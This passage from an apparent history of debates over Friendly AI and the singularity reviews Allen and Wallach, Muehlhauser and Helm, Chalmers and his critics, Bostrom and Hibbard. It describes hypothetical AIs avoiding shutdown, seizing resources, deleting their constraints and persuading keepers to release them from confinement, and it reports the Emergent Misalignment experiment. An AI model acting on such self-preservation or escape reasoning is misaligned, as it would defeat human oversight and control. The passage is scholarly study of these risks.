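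Allen and Wallach state these doubts most fully in their reply to Steve Omohundro in the volume by Eden and colleagues. Omohundro had repeated Kurzweil's forecast that machines with the computing power of a human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Allen and Wallach answer that nobody knows how much computing power a brain has. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, but its genes encode at least 80 potassium channels, 50 peptide receptors and perhaps 1,000 receptors of unknown function. Scientists could not say how many computations a second even the worm performs. Kurzweil defended his forecast by arguing that an error of many orders of magnitude would delay the Singularity only moderately, because computing power grows exponentially. Allen and Wallach reply that intelligence depends on how the parts fit together, so no amount of computing power guarantees it. IBM's quiz-playing computer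 Watson, like a tractor, could do many things that no squirrel can, but it lacked a squirrel's basic ability to adapt.

That is a good argument against using the speed of computer chips to predict when AI will arrive. It hardly applies to Yudkowsky, whose chapter in the same volume gives no date and makes no forecast from computing power.

Omohundro had argued that a rational robot whose only goal was to play chess would behave like a human sociopath fixated on the game. Allen and Wallach accuse him of what Yudkowsky called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the assumption that a machine will do something because it can. The accusation is mistaken, because Omohundro did supply a motive. A robot built to win at chess has a use for more computing power and a reason to avoid being switched off. Their other objection is stronger. They doubt that antisocial behaviour would serve the robot's goal, and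 they point out that cooperation has evolved in many species, even bacteria. They accept that people will need careful design to get machines they can live with, but want it to start from the forms of moral agency that evolution has produced, not from a theory of perfect rationality.

### Two communities

By then Allen and Wallach had answered the complaint that their book slighted Friendly AI. In a chapter for *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 MIT Press collection, they describe two groups that formed around different expectations. Machine ethicists shared the cautious outlook of computer scientists, who were focused on the next technical threshold. The other group, which they call singularitarians, expected human-like and superhuman systems in the near future and worried about the danger to human existence. They name the Singularity Institute as the leading example of this group.

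They single out Yudkowsky's work on stable goal systems. They write that success would be obviously valuable for artificial moral agents, but they ask whether he will succeed and what other advances would be needed before anyone could use the result. They make the same point about machine learning. Its usefulness for teaching machines to make moral decisions is obvious, they write, but discussing that use is speculative until researchers have sophisticated methods.

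Yudkowsky had put stable goals first on his list in 2004, so Allen and Wallach had found the right part of his programme. They were less fair about its motive, which was Yudkowsky's fear that nobody would get around to the problem in time. The case for starting early depends on how long the problem takes to solve compared with how long AI takes to arrive, so even a machine ethicist who thought superhuman AI was a hundred years away could accept it.

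The British philosopher Steve Torrance came close to this position in 2012. He wrote that the literature on the Singularity was perhaps useful for showing how AI might reach new degrees of intelligence and independence, especially once AI systems helped to design their successors. He cited Yudkowsky's texts of 2001 and 2008 and thought this possibility made it even more important to stress the urgency of machine ethics. Torrance treated the emergence of friendly AI as a task for machine ethics, whereas Wallach and Allen had left it to another field.

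The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), which grew out of the 2005 symposium, also included a chapter by Hall on the ethics of self-improving machines. The Andersons advised their colleagues that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They had ordinary machines in mind, but Yudkowsky's allies found the remark useful and quoted it.

Allen and Wallach ended their answer by welcoming more collaboration between the two groups, which took some years to come. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, from a later project, describes machine ethics and value alignment as potentially complementary fields. By then leading AI researchers had taken up value alignment, the newer name for much of what Yudkowsky had worked on, and machine ethicists no longer had to treat it as the concern of singularitarians.

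### Allen's reply to Yudkowsky

The most direct exchange between the two sides is in the volume by Eden and colleagues, where Allen's two-page "Friendly Advice?" follows Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

Allen was reviewing old material. Yudkowsky's thirteen pages are the opening of his 2008 chapter, and most of them go back to the 2006 draft. The newest published work in his references dates from 2004. He lists a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as forthcoming, though other contributors cite it seventy pages earlier with its 2007 publication date. The excerpt includes the examples of the giant cheesecakes, the communist AI and the camouflaged tanks, but leaves out the comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile, an omission that matters for one of Allen's complaints.

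Yudkowsky warns against choosing the wrong target and against assuming that a system will work outside the conditions in which it was tested. Allen grants that these warnings "can hardly be faulted" as rules of thumb, but he compares them to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is true but of no practical use. Engineers, he argues, need a platform as well as a target. They usually choose one that already exists, then go through cycles of testing and refinement. Allen asks where somebody who wants to program a Friendly AI should begin.

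Allen does not discuss Yudkowsky's one concrete suggestion, that an AI might verify each change to its own code by formal proof. But that suggestion is only a sketch, and it would not settle which goals programmers should start with. Allen is largely right that the chapter states a problem and gives little help with solving it.

Allen's detailed objections are weaker. He calls it facile for Yudkowsky to say that programmers who want an AI to discover the orbits of the planets "need know only the math of Bayesian probability theory", the theory of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Yudkowsky was contrasting that theory with Newtonian mechanics, which the programmers do not need to know because the AI can work it out for itself. Allen then asks whether Bayesian theory could also discover "nice" AI, and if not, why not. Yudkowsky had already answered this with his communist AI, arguing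 that evidence can correct a prediction but cannot supply the value judgement.

The tank story did not impress Allen either. He had heard it more than 25 years before, and if its lesson was not to rely on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, he thought that was hardly new. But Yudkowsky meant it to show that testing can mislead when conditions change. That point applies to the cycles of testing and refinement that Allen recommends, which work for bridges and cars because engineers can examine a failure and build a better version. Allen does not say what engineers would do about an AI that fails only once it is too powerful for them to correct.

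Allen's complaint about the references is entirely fair. Many books and articles on well-behaved autonomous machines had come out since 2004, some of them proposing specific architectures, and he wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them was on the right track. They included *Moral Machines*, which Allen co-wrote but did not mention.

Allen also objects that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhumanly intelligent AI with no clue about how the flash occurs, and calls this a jump "straight to sci fi". The jump comes partly from Hibbard, who had written about superintelligent machines and whose proposal Yudkowsky is examining by asking what would happen if it worked. Still, a reader of the 2012 chapter had reason to want an explanation, and Yudkowsky had offered one, the nuclear pile, in the pages he left out. It would not have satisfied Allen, because it doesn't indicate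 which kind of AI research might lead to a sudden jump.

Allen's last objection is that nobody can assess the dangers of superhuman AI without some knowledge of how engineers will build it. He argues that the risks of explicit, top-down reasoning may be quite different from those of implicit, bottom-up processes, and that machines descended from self-driving cars may go wrong in different ways from machines descended from military robots. Yudkowsky would have accepted some of this, since he thought designs that their makers understand were much safer than trained networks that merely seem to work. But he did not compare the dangers of the two routes, and he wrote as if only the goal a superintelligence ends up with mattered. Programmers can read an explicit rule and argue about it before they switch the machine on, but they need other ways to find out what values a network has absorbed from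 examples.

### Whether machine ethics would scale

Yudkowsky's colleagues also complained that machine ethicists were working on methods that would fail for a superintelligence. Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton presented two short papers at a philosophy and computing conference in Tokyo in October 2009, one on machine ethics and superintelligence and one on which form of consequentialism a moral machine should follow. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both of the institute, drew on these papers for a longer treatment in the same volume as Allen's reply.

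Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty, modesty and other virtues. They write instead of a "machine superoptimizer", which is very good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. They then ask readers to imagine a Golem Genie, which has unlimited power and takes every word literally, like the golem of Jewish folklore that did exactly as told. It will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. If it gets none, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a superoptimizer to be similarly powerful and literal.

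They applied this test to the machine ethicists' methods, beginning with top-down designs. Told to maximise pleasure, the machine might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience. Told to satisfy human desires, it would have to deal with desires that conflict, both between people and within one person. It might be easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Separate rules that limit how the machine may pursue its goals would be obstacles to those goals, and the machine could delete the rules or build another machine without them. A rule inside the goals, such as "do not harm humans", requires exact definitions of "harm" and "human", which nobody has.

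Bottom-up designs fail for another reason. A machine that learns ethics from cases may learn the wrong principle from an accidental pattern in them, and a superoptimizer will create situations that none of the cases resemble. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with the tank story too. In their version, which the philosophers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told in 1992, the weather is reversed, with the tanks in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. The reversal strengthens the suspicion that the story is folklore, though networks do make this type of mistake.

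People also can't simply tell the machine what they value, because they don't know. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One praised the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually chosen was solemn.

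Muehlhauser and Helm's remedy is to extrapolate people's values, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They suggest starting with the brain, which seems to value things in more than one way, through habits that repeat whatever worked before and through a slower system that pictures the results of an action. If the slower system is more consistent, and is the one people would endorse on reflection, researchers might extract a person's values from it alone. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they do not know whose values to extrapolate or by what procedure, how far different people's values would converge, or whether a machine would keep the extrapolated values as it improved itself.

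Muehlhauser and Helm's argument depends heavily on the genie taking its instructions literally. Wallach and Allen had also rejected pure top-down design, and had proposed adding emotions and social understanding partly because bare rules are so rigid. Muehlhauser and Helm do not test such a hybrid. They concede they cannot show that every moral theory would end badly, and invite readers to try the remaining ones.

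The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú wrote the printed reply in the volume by Eden and colleagues. He accepts the term "superoptimizer" but rejects almost everything else. He argues that ethics has no universal foundation and that every community has its own code, built on "the shifting sands of prejudices and opinions". Researchers might therefore describe what people's values statistically have in common, or invent a new ethics, but they could never discover the true one. He adds that bodies shape values, because a creature feels the world through its body, so a machine with a different body and mind will have its own ethics.

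Vallverdú's first point somewhat weakens Muehlhauser and Helm's case, since value extrapolation works best if people's considered wishes agree, and he gives a reason to expect that they won't. But Muehlhauser and Helm were not looking for ethical truths that hold independently of human wishes. Vallverdú's point about bodies supports their case more than it weakens it. If a superoptimizer will naturally have alien values, and no one could stop it from acting on them, its designers have even more reason to worry about what those values are.

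AI research took the bottom-up route, on a scale that nobody in this debate had planned for. Engineers built capable systems by training very large neural networks on human writing, using backpropagation, the method whose early enthusiasts Yudkowsky had compared to alchemists. The result resembles, in some ways, a machine that I. J. Good imagined in 1982, which would read discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, then form its own theories from them. In Carnegie Council's 2022 conversation *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Wallach names the program Delphi as the first serious attempt at a machine that makes moral judgements, and Allen, who had co-written a pointed critique of it, says the project disturbed him. Allen was right that the route would shape the risks. A model trained on human writing usually interprets "harm" as a person means it,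 so comparing it to a literal-minded genie is misleading, and the greater worry is what else it learns from its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, it began to give malicious advice and praise the enslavement of humans by AI. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security. Knowing the engineering path let researchers run that experiment, as Allen would have wished, and they found the kind of failure that Yudkowsky had tried to describe with the tanks.

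## The philosophy journals: whether the argument deserved a philosopher's time

Before 2010, academic philosophers had written very little about the intelligence explosion. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and he thought this a shame. His article took up 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

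Chalmers wrote from outside the institute but knew its work well. He first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, as he recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), and his article began as a talk at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He argued that the subject deserved philosophers' attention because an intelligence explosion might cure every disease or end the human race, so even a small chance of one was a good reason to think about how to influence the outcome. The possibility also gave practical importance to some old philosophical questions, such as whether a more rational being would have better values.

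### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He defines three levels of ability. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

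1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. In 1996 Yudkowsky had extrapolated the growth of computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, though Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both the date and the method. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

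Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can think ahead should manage it much faster. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent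 outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

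The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers saw that it needs a further assumption, the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%. Whether the gains would hold up is the question Yudkowsky raised with the ratio in his nuclear pile, and Chalmers could not answer it either. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability already have large effects among people, since Turing designed the computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. That comparison makes the thesis more plausible for one step, but it is weak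 evidence for dozens of generations.

Chalmers also tried not to rely on a single measure of intelligence. His argument works for any ability that lets whoever has it create systems with more of it, and programming is a likely candidate. If people can write programs that program better than they do, programming ability may explode. Other abilities will rise with it only to the extent that they correlate with the ability to program, or to build systems that have those other abilities. He thought such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he left its extent open.

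Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build more intelligent systems. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

### Pigliucci's attack

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher trained in biology, heard Chalmers give the talk at the City University of New York and attacked it online the next day. He wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction, joked about Chalmers's haircut, and complained that performances like this gave philosophy a bad name. According to Pigliucci, Chalmers had merely extrapolated the growth of computing power, had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and had offered no positive reason to accept any of his premises. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument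 to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. He also argued that if a superintelligence in a simulated world became a threat, people could unplug the computer.

The philosopher Richard Brown, in *The Singularity, Again*, replied that he had been at the same talk and that Pigliucci had misunderstood the argument. Brown couldn't remember whether Chalmers had used the word "extrapolation", but he was sure the argument did not depend on it, because Chalmers had reasoned from what blind evolution had already achieved. He thought Pigliucci's insults harmed philosophy's reputation more than the talk had.

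The published article supports Brown. Chalmers defines his three levels, argues for each premise and rejects hardware trends as a guide to dates. His definition of a defeater also rules out Pigliucci's empty reading of it. Pigliucci's stronger objection was that nobody knew how to measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+. Block raised a related worry at a seminar that Brown also describes, that human intelligence may be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. Chalmers partly answers both objections with a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence, but it does rely on correlations between abilities that he could not demonstrate.

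### Constraining what an AI values and what it can reach

Chalmers then asks how people could improve the chances of a good outcome, which is where he comes closest to Friendly AI. In a footnote he says that *Creating Friendly AI* treats most of the same issues in much more depth, and he credits it to the Singularity Institute without naming Yudkowsky. He also cites the 2008 chapter that Yudkowsky had replaced it with.

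He divides the precautions into internal constraints, which concern the AI system and especially its values, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. Among internal constraints, he prefers starting from human beings, because enhanced or emulated brains would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Those values are imperfect, but people understand the imperfections well. However, he doubts that anyone could stop other kinds of AI research, which might succeed sooner.

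Designers have to choose the values of an AI that does not start from a human brain. If they make it value the fulfilment of human values, whatever those are, it could achieve its goal by changing what people want. If they instead make it value what people value, such as science and peace, it could end up competing with people over those things. An AI that intends no harm could still be dangerous. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, Chalmers writes, people cannot expect to survive in the long run.

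Getting the values into the machine is a separate problem, and it varies with the type of AI. Programmers who build a system on decision theory can write its utility function themselves. If a system learns or evolves, they can only influence what it becomes by rewarding or selecting certain kinds of action. Chalmers gave these differences only a couple of paragraphs. Two years later Allen complained that Yudkowsky ignored them.

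Chalmers disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about proof. He says the 2008 chapter aims for "provably friendly AI", a system whose makers can prove that it will always have certain benign values and that every system it creates will have them too. He considers this ideal worth aiming for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI+ to come from such a heavily constrained approach. He has a similar doubt about the advice in *Creating Friendly AI*, which requires a particular goal-based architecture that people might not use. As a more modest precaution, he suggests giving the first AI systems a strong aversion to creating successors and then studying each generation before allowing the next, though he calls this very far from foolproof.

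Chalmers also questioned an assumption that Yudkowsky had treated as settled. Yudkowsky held that nothing about a being's goals follows from its intelligence, which is close to David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Designers would then find it harder to determine an AI's values, but might have less need to. Chalmers noted several ways this reasoning could fail. For example, greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he observed that an old dispute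 in ethics might now have enormous practical consequences.

The obvious external constraint is to build the AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. Chalmers calls the perfect version of this a leakproof singularity, and argues that it is impossible or at least pointless. An AI with no effect on people is useless to them, and information gets out as soon as they observe it. An AI+ that can talk to its makers could tell them how many lives it would save if they released it. Chalmers cites Yudkowsky's 2002 experiments, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. Even without conversation, an AI++ with access to human texts could model its observers' psychology and act in ways that led them to free it.

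This also answers Pigliucci, because the machine would be trying to persuade the people who could unplug it. Chalmers also objected to unplugging on moral grounds. If the simulated beings were conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, so he preferred to slow the simulation down. He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, which would be less able to escape. He advised designers to avoid communicating with these systems and to give them as little information about people as possible. AI developers later did the opposite, training their systems on human writing from the start.

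### The symposium of 2012

At a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the subject would suit a special issue of the journal, as Awret recalls in his *Introduction* (2012). They received enough commentaries to fill two. There were 26 in all, and the contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. Chalmers gave a rough count of their attitudes in his reply:

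- About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely.
- Another eleven or so leaned that way, or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically.
- Three were mildly sceptical.
- About seven were sceptical outright.

These add up to 25, because Chalmers did not classify Brown, who wrote about consciousness. The journal had invited some of the commentaries and received others as submissions, so the count does not represent philosophers in general. Chalmers wanted critics to say which premise they rejected, and he only partly succeeded. By his count, three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail.

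One of those three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), objects in his six-page *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* that a series of improvements will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. He also denies that any method of building AI can be extended forever. Chalmers replies that his formal argument already stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, and that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, after which he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He adds that even if intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, speed and numbers might do almost as well. He imagines a machine that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years.

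Chalmers is right about the logic, but his stipulation does not remove McDermott's worry. A critic can accept the definition and still deny that every generation will improve by the minimum amount, which, as Chalmers acknowledges, amounts to denying the proportionality thesis. He thought his argument's success might depend largely on that thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

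A teacher at one of his talks, in Berkeley, had found a neat way to test the argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher can train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Hardly anyone will believe this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Defenders of Good's argument can say that designing machines differs from teaching in both respects, but they have to argue for that.

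The philosopher Daniel Dennett barely discussed the singularity in his commentary. Chalmers found only one concrete objection in it, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

Dennett treated the article as a mystery story whose real subject was Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Chalmers believes that consciousness is a further fact, which no description of physical processes logically guarantees. But he also argues that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, the person would almost certainly stay conscious. Dennett thought this argument should have led Chalmers to give up his belief in a further fact, and offered seven psychological explanations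 of why it had not, including faith and fame. Chalmers replied that the argument shows only that if there is a gap between neurons and consciousness, there is an equal gap between chips and consciousness. The dispute does not bear on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

McDermott thought people should worry instead about environmental catastrophe leading to nuclear war, and Dennett thought they should worry about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers accepted that other topics may be more important but denied that this makes the singularity unimportant. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of one in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

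At the other extreme, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. If the universe expanded for ever, its black holes would evaporate, which he says would violate quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse. The collapse would break the second law of thermodynamics unless some intelligence steered it in a very particular way. Carbon-based life could not survive the heat, so the intelligence must be artificial. Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to judge the physics, but expects most physicists to question several of the steps. He adds that even if they are all correct, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the intelligence might be neither carbon-based nor artificial, and Tipler doesn't show that an AI would have to be cleverer than a human to do the steering.

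### Three commentaries on safety

About twelve of the 26 commentaries were mainly about whether there would be a singularity, or AI at all. Six were about consciousness or personal identity, three about what a singularity would be like, and two about links with science fiction and theology. Only three were mainly about how to get a good outcome, and none was by a philosopher. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to hold back other AI projects. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, analysed how to confine an AI, and thought people should never release it, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers disagreed because he expected somebody to build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and thought it better for the first one to be benign.

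The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people need to shape an AI's values. He compared the conflict between humans and machines to the conflict between generations, in which the old want to hold on to power, and he proposed managing it with law and contracts. The old could pay the young to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that the young are not vastly more powerful than the old. He added that people might have too little to offer an AI+, which might also see no reason to respect their laws, and that relations between invading and indigenous societies are not an encouraging precedent. *AI Survival Stories*, a later philosophical paper about AI and human survival, similarly doubts that people could deter AI systems much more powerful than themselves, because deterrence requires some comparability of power.

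Most of the commentaries on safety and on what a singularity would be like did not discuss Chalmers's article in much depth. He thought this appropriate, because he had said least about those topics. But his discussion of Hume and Kant gave philosophers a way into the subject, and hardly any of them used it. Awret finds Kantian elements in two commentaries, but those are by Tipler and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who are not philosophers. The writer Pamela McCorduck came near the central difficulty when she argued that human values are too varied for any simple constraint. The philosophers mostly discussed whether a superintelligence was possible or whether a person could survive as a computer program. They spent very little time on Yudkowsky's question of how to give a superintelligence good goals.

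### Insiders in academic publications

People close to the Singularity Institute wrote in philosophical publications about whether the argument deserved a philosopher's time. Bostrom, who only arguably belongs in that group, wrote one piece with Yudkowsky and another with Muehlhauser, who was by then MIRI's executive director.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, moves from ordinary problems to strange ones and never uses the term Friendly AI. It begins with a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants although it isn't given their race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky devote a large part of the chapter to the moral status of machines, and argue that, other things being equal, it should make no difference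 whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin their argument about safety with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. They could predict only that the moves would tend to lead to a win. The makers of an AGI would be in the same position with much more at stake. They could not check its behaviour in every situation, because nobody can list the situations, so they would have to verify what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the makers to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that the design is very, very safe. They accept that this sounds bad, but see no other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence.

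Bostrom and Yudkowsky then imagine that Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. This is the same problem as Russell and Norvig's AI of 1800, but they take it further. Archimedes could not have solved it by letting the machine's values change at random, because most random changes to an ethical code make it worse. Nor should he have built in an improved version of Greek ethics, since he did not know which parts were wrong. They ask what method he could have followed, with no more moral insight than he had, to make a machine that would recognise the later rejection of slavery as progress. They call this perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics and do not claim to have met it.

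Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) are much more direct in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a seven-page article in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's journal *Think*. They argue that machines will probably become far better than people at steering the future, whether or not they are conscious, and that the change could be sudden. One reason is Good's feedback loop, and another is what they call computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence takes much longer to arrive than fast hardware, the first human-level AI will appear in a world full of cheap computers, and copies of it could soon outnumber people.

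Like Minsky, Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a machine that tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis and takes the resources people depend on to do it. They argue that almost any other goal would give a machine the same reason to take those resources. The machine would also recognise that people will try to stop it, which makes them a threat to its goal. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom also say that, because people will design these machines, it "may be possible", though challenging, to give the machines goals that are friendly to human concerns.

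They refer readers to Chalmers's reply for answers to many objections and answer a few themselves. They argue that confining an AI would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that a rival team might be less careful. They reply to those who think it is too early to start that economic incentives favour speed over safety, and they list work that researchers can do already, such as studying how an AI could keep its goals when its picture of the world changes. They also consider the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that people should think of the robots that replace them as their "mind children". They answer that even someone willing to make way for such children would have to work hard to ensure that the children did something more worthwhile than calculate the digits of pi.

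They are far more confident than Chalmers about Hume and Kant. They call the idea that greater intelligence makes an AI more moral "sheer anthropomorphism", and point out that plenty of clever people are immoral. That is good evidence against a simple link between intelligence and morality, but a Kantian can reply that clever, immoral people are not fully rational. The philosopher Leonard Dung later gave a better argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* Changing a goal is usually bad by the standards of that goal. Someone who wants their football team to win, for example, has a reason not to start supporting the other side. So a superintelligence with a harmful goal would normally keep it, even if it could judge that the goal was immoral. To answer this, a Kantian would have to show that the judgement itself would move the machine to change its goal.

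Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn against locking in the values of one era, as the Cambridge chapter does. They suggest an algorithm that amounts to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but do not use that name.

*Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly* (Boyles and Joaquin, 2020), a three-page reply in *AI & Society*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that superintelligent AIs, if they arise, will not be that friendly. It cites work by the logicians Greg Restall and Gillian Russell on another problem that goes back to Hume, that statements of fact alone never entail a statement about what anyone ought to do. Boyles had already raised this problem in his 2015 thesis, *Problems on the implementations of artificial moral agents and the singularity*, against every main approach to building moral machines. He returned to it in *Can’t Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (2024),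 where he asks whether machines that acquire their ethics through learning or evolution can make genuine moral judgements.

The gap between "is" and "ought" limits what the algorithm in *Think* can achieve. If it works as planned, it discovers a fact about what people would value under certain conditions, which doesn't prove those values right. But a machine doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is" to be friendly. Its designers supply the "ought" when they make those values its goal, as the makers of a chess computer supply the goal of winning. A machine could also treat people well without making genuine moral judgements, which is all that Wallach and Allen asked of their artificial moral agents. Hume's problem is therefore a reason to doubt that a Friendly AI would know what is truly good, but it doesn't show that nobody can build one.

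Sparrow (2023) raises a different objection in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, one that applies even if the designers succeed. A superintelligence that looked after people would still rule them, and he argues that nobody should want to be its pet. Chalmers had partly shared this concern in 2010. In a world with AI++, he most wanted people to become superintelligent themselves and live with the machines as equals. He preferred this even to living among machines that cared about human happiness above everything else.

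## AI researchers who shared the aim and proposed other designs

Chalmers doubted that the first machine more intelligent than people would come with a proof that it would behave well. Several AI researchers also doubted this, and some had their own designs. Bill Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore all wanted very intelligent machines to be safe for people, but thought Yudkowsky was taking the wrong approach.

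Their ties to the institute differed. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and was an outsider throughout his disputes with Yudkowsky, though by November 2015 he listed MIRI as a second affiliation. Goertzel is a borderline case because he was the Singularity Institute's director of research in the late 2000s. Loosemore listed only Wells College, in New York State, as his affiliation in his 2014 paper.

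### Machines that love people

Hibbard (2001) made his proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, an article in *Computer Graphics*, where he usually wrote a column about visualisation. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and thought Kurzweil's estimate of thirty too optimistic. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in its rules, as a lawyer would.

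Hibbard wanted to shape the machine's motives instead. Anything that learns needs values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and in people those values are emotions. He proposed to give the machine one basic emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were not. The more intelligent machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would count as rewards too.

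Hibbard foresaw some of the problems. A machine built to maximise average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, because they would raise the average. He therefore wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values her children, and to work hardest for those who needed it most. He also wanted it to have no interests of its own, because people would not understand its thinking well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

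Hibbard's 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* no longer fixes the machine's definition of happiness in advance. One set of learning processes keeps learning who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first set recognises it. Long-term happiness counts for much more than immediate pleasure, which should stop the machine from drugging everyone. The dead may stay in the calculation at the lowest possible value, so that killing an unhappy person never improves the score.

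### The galaxy of smiling faces

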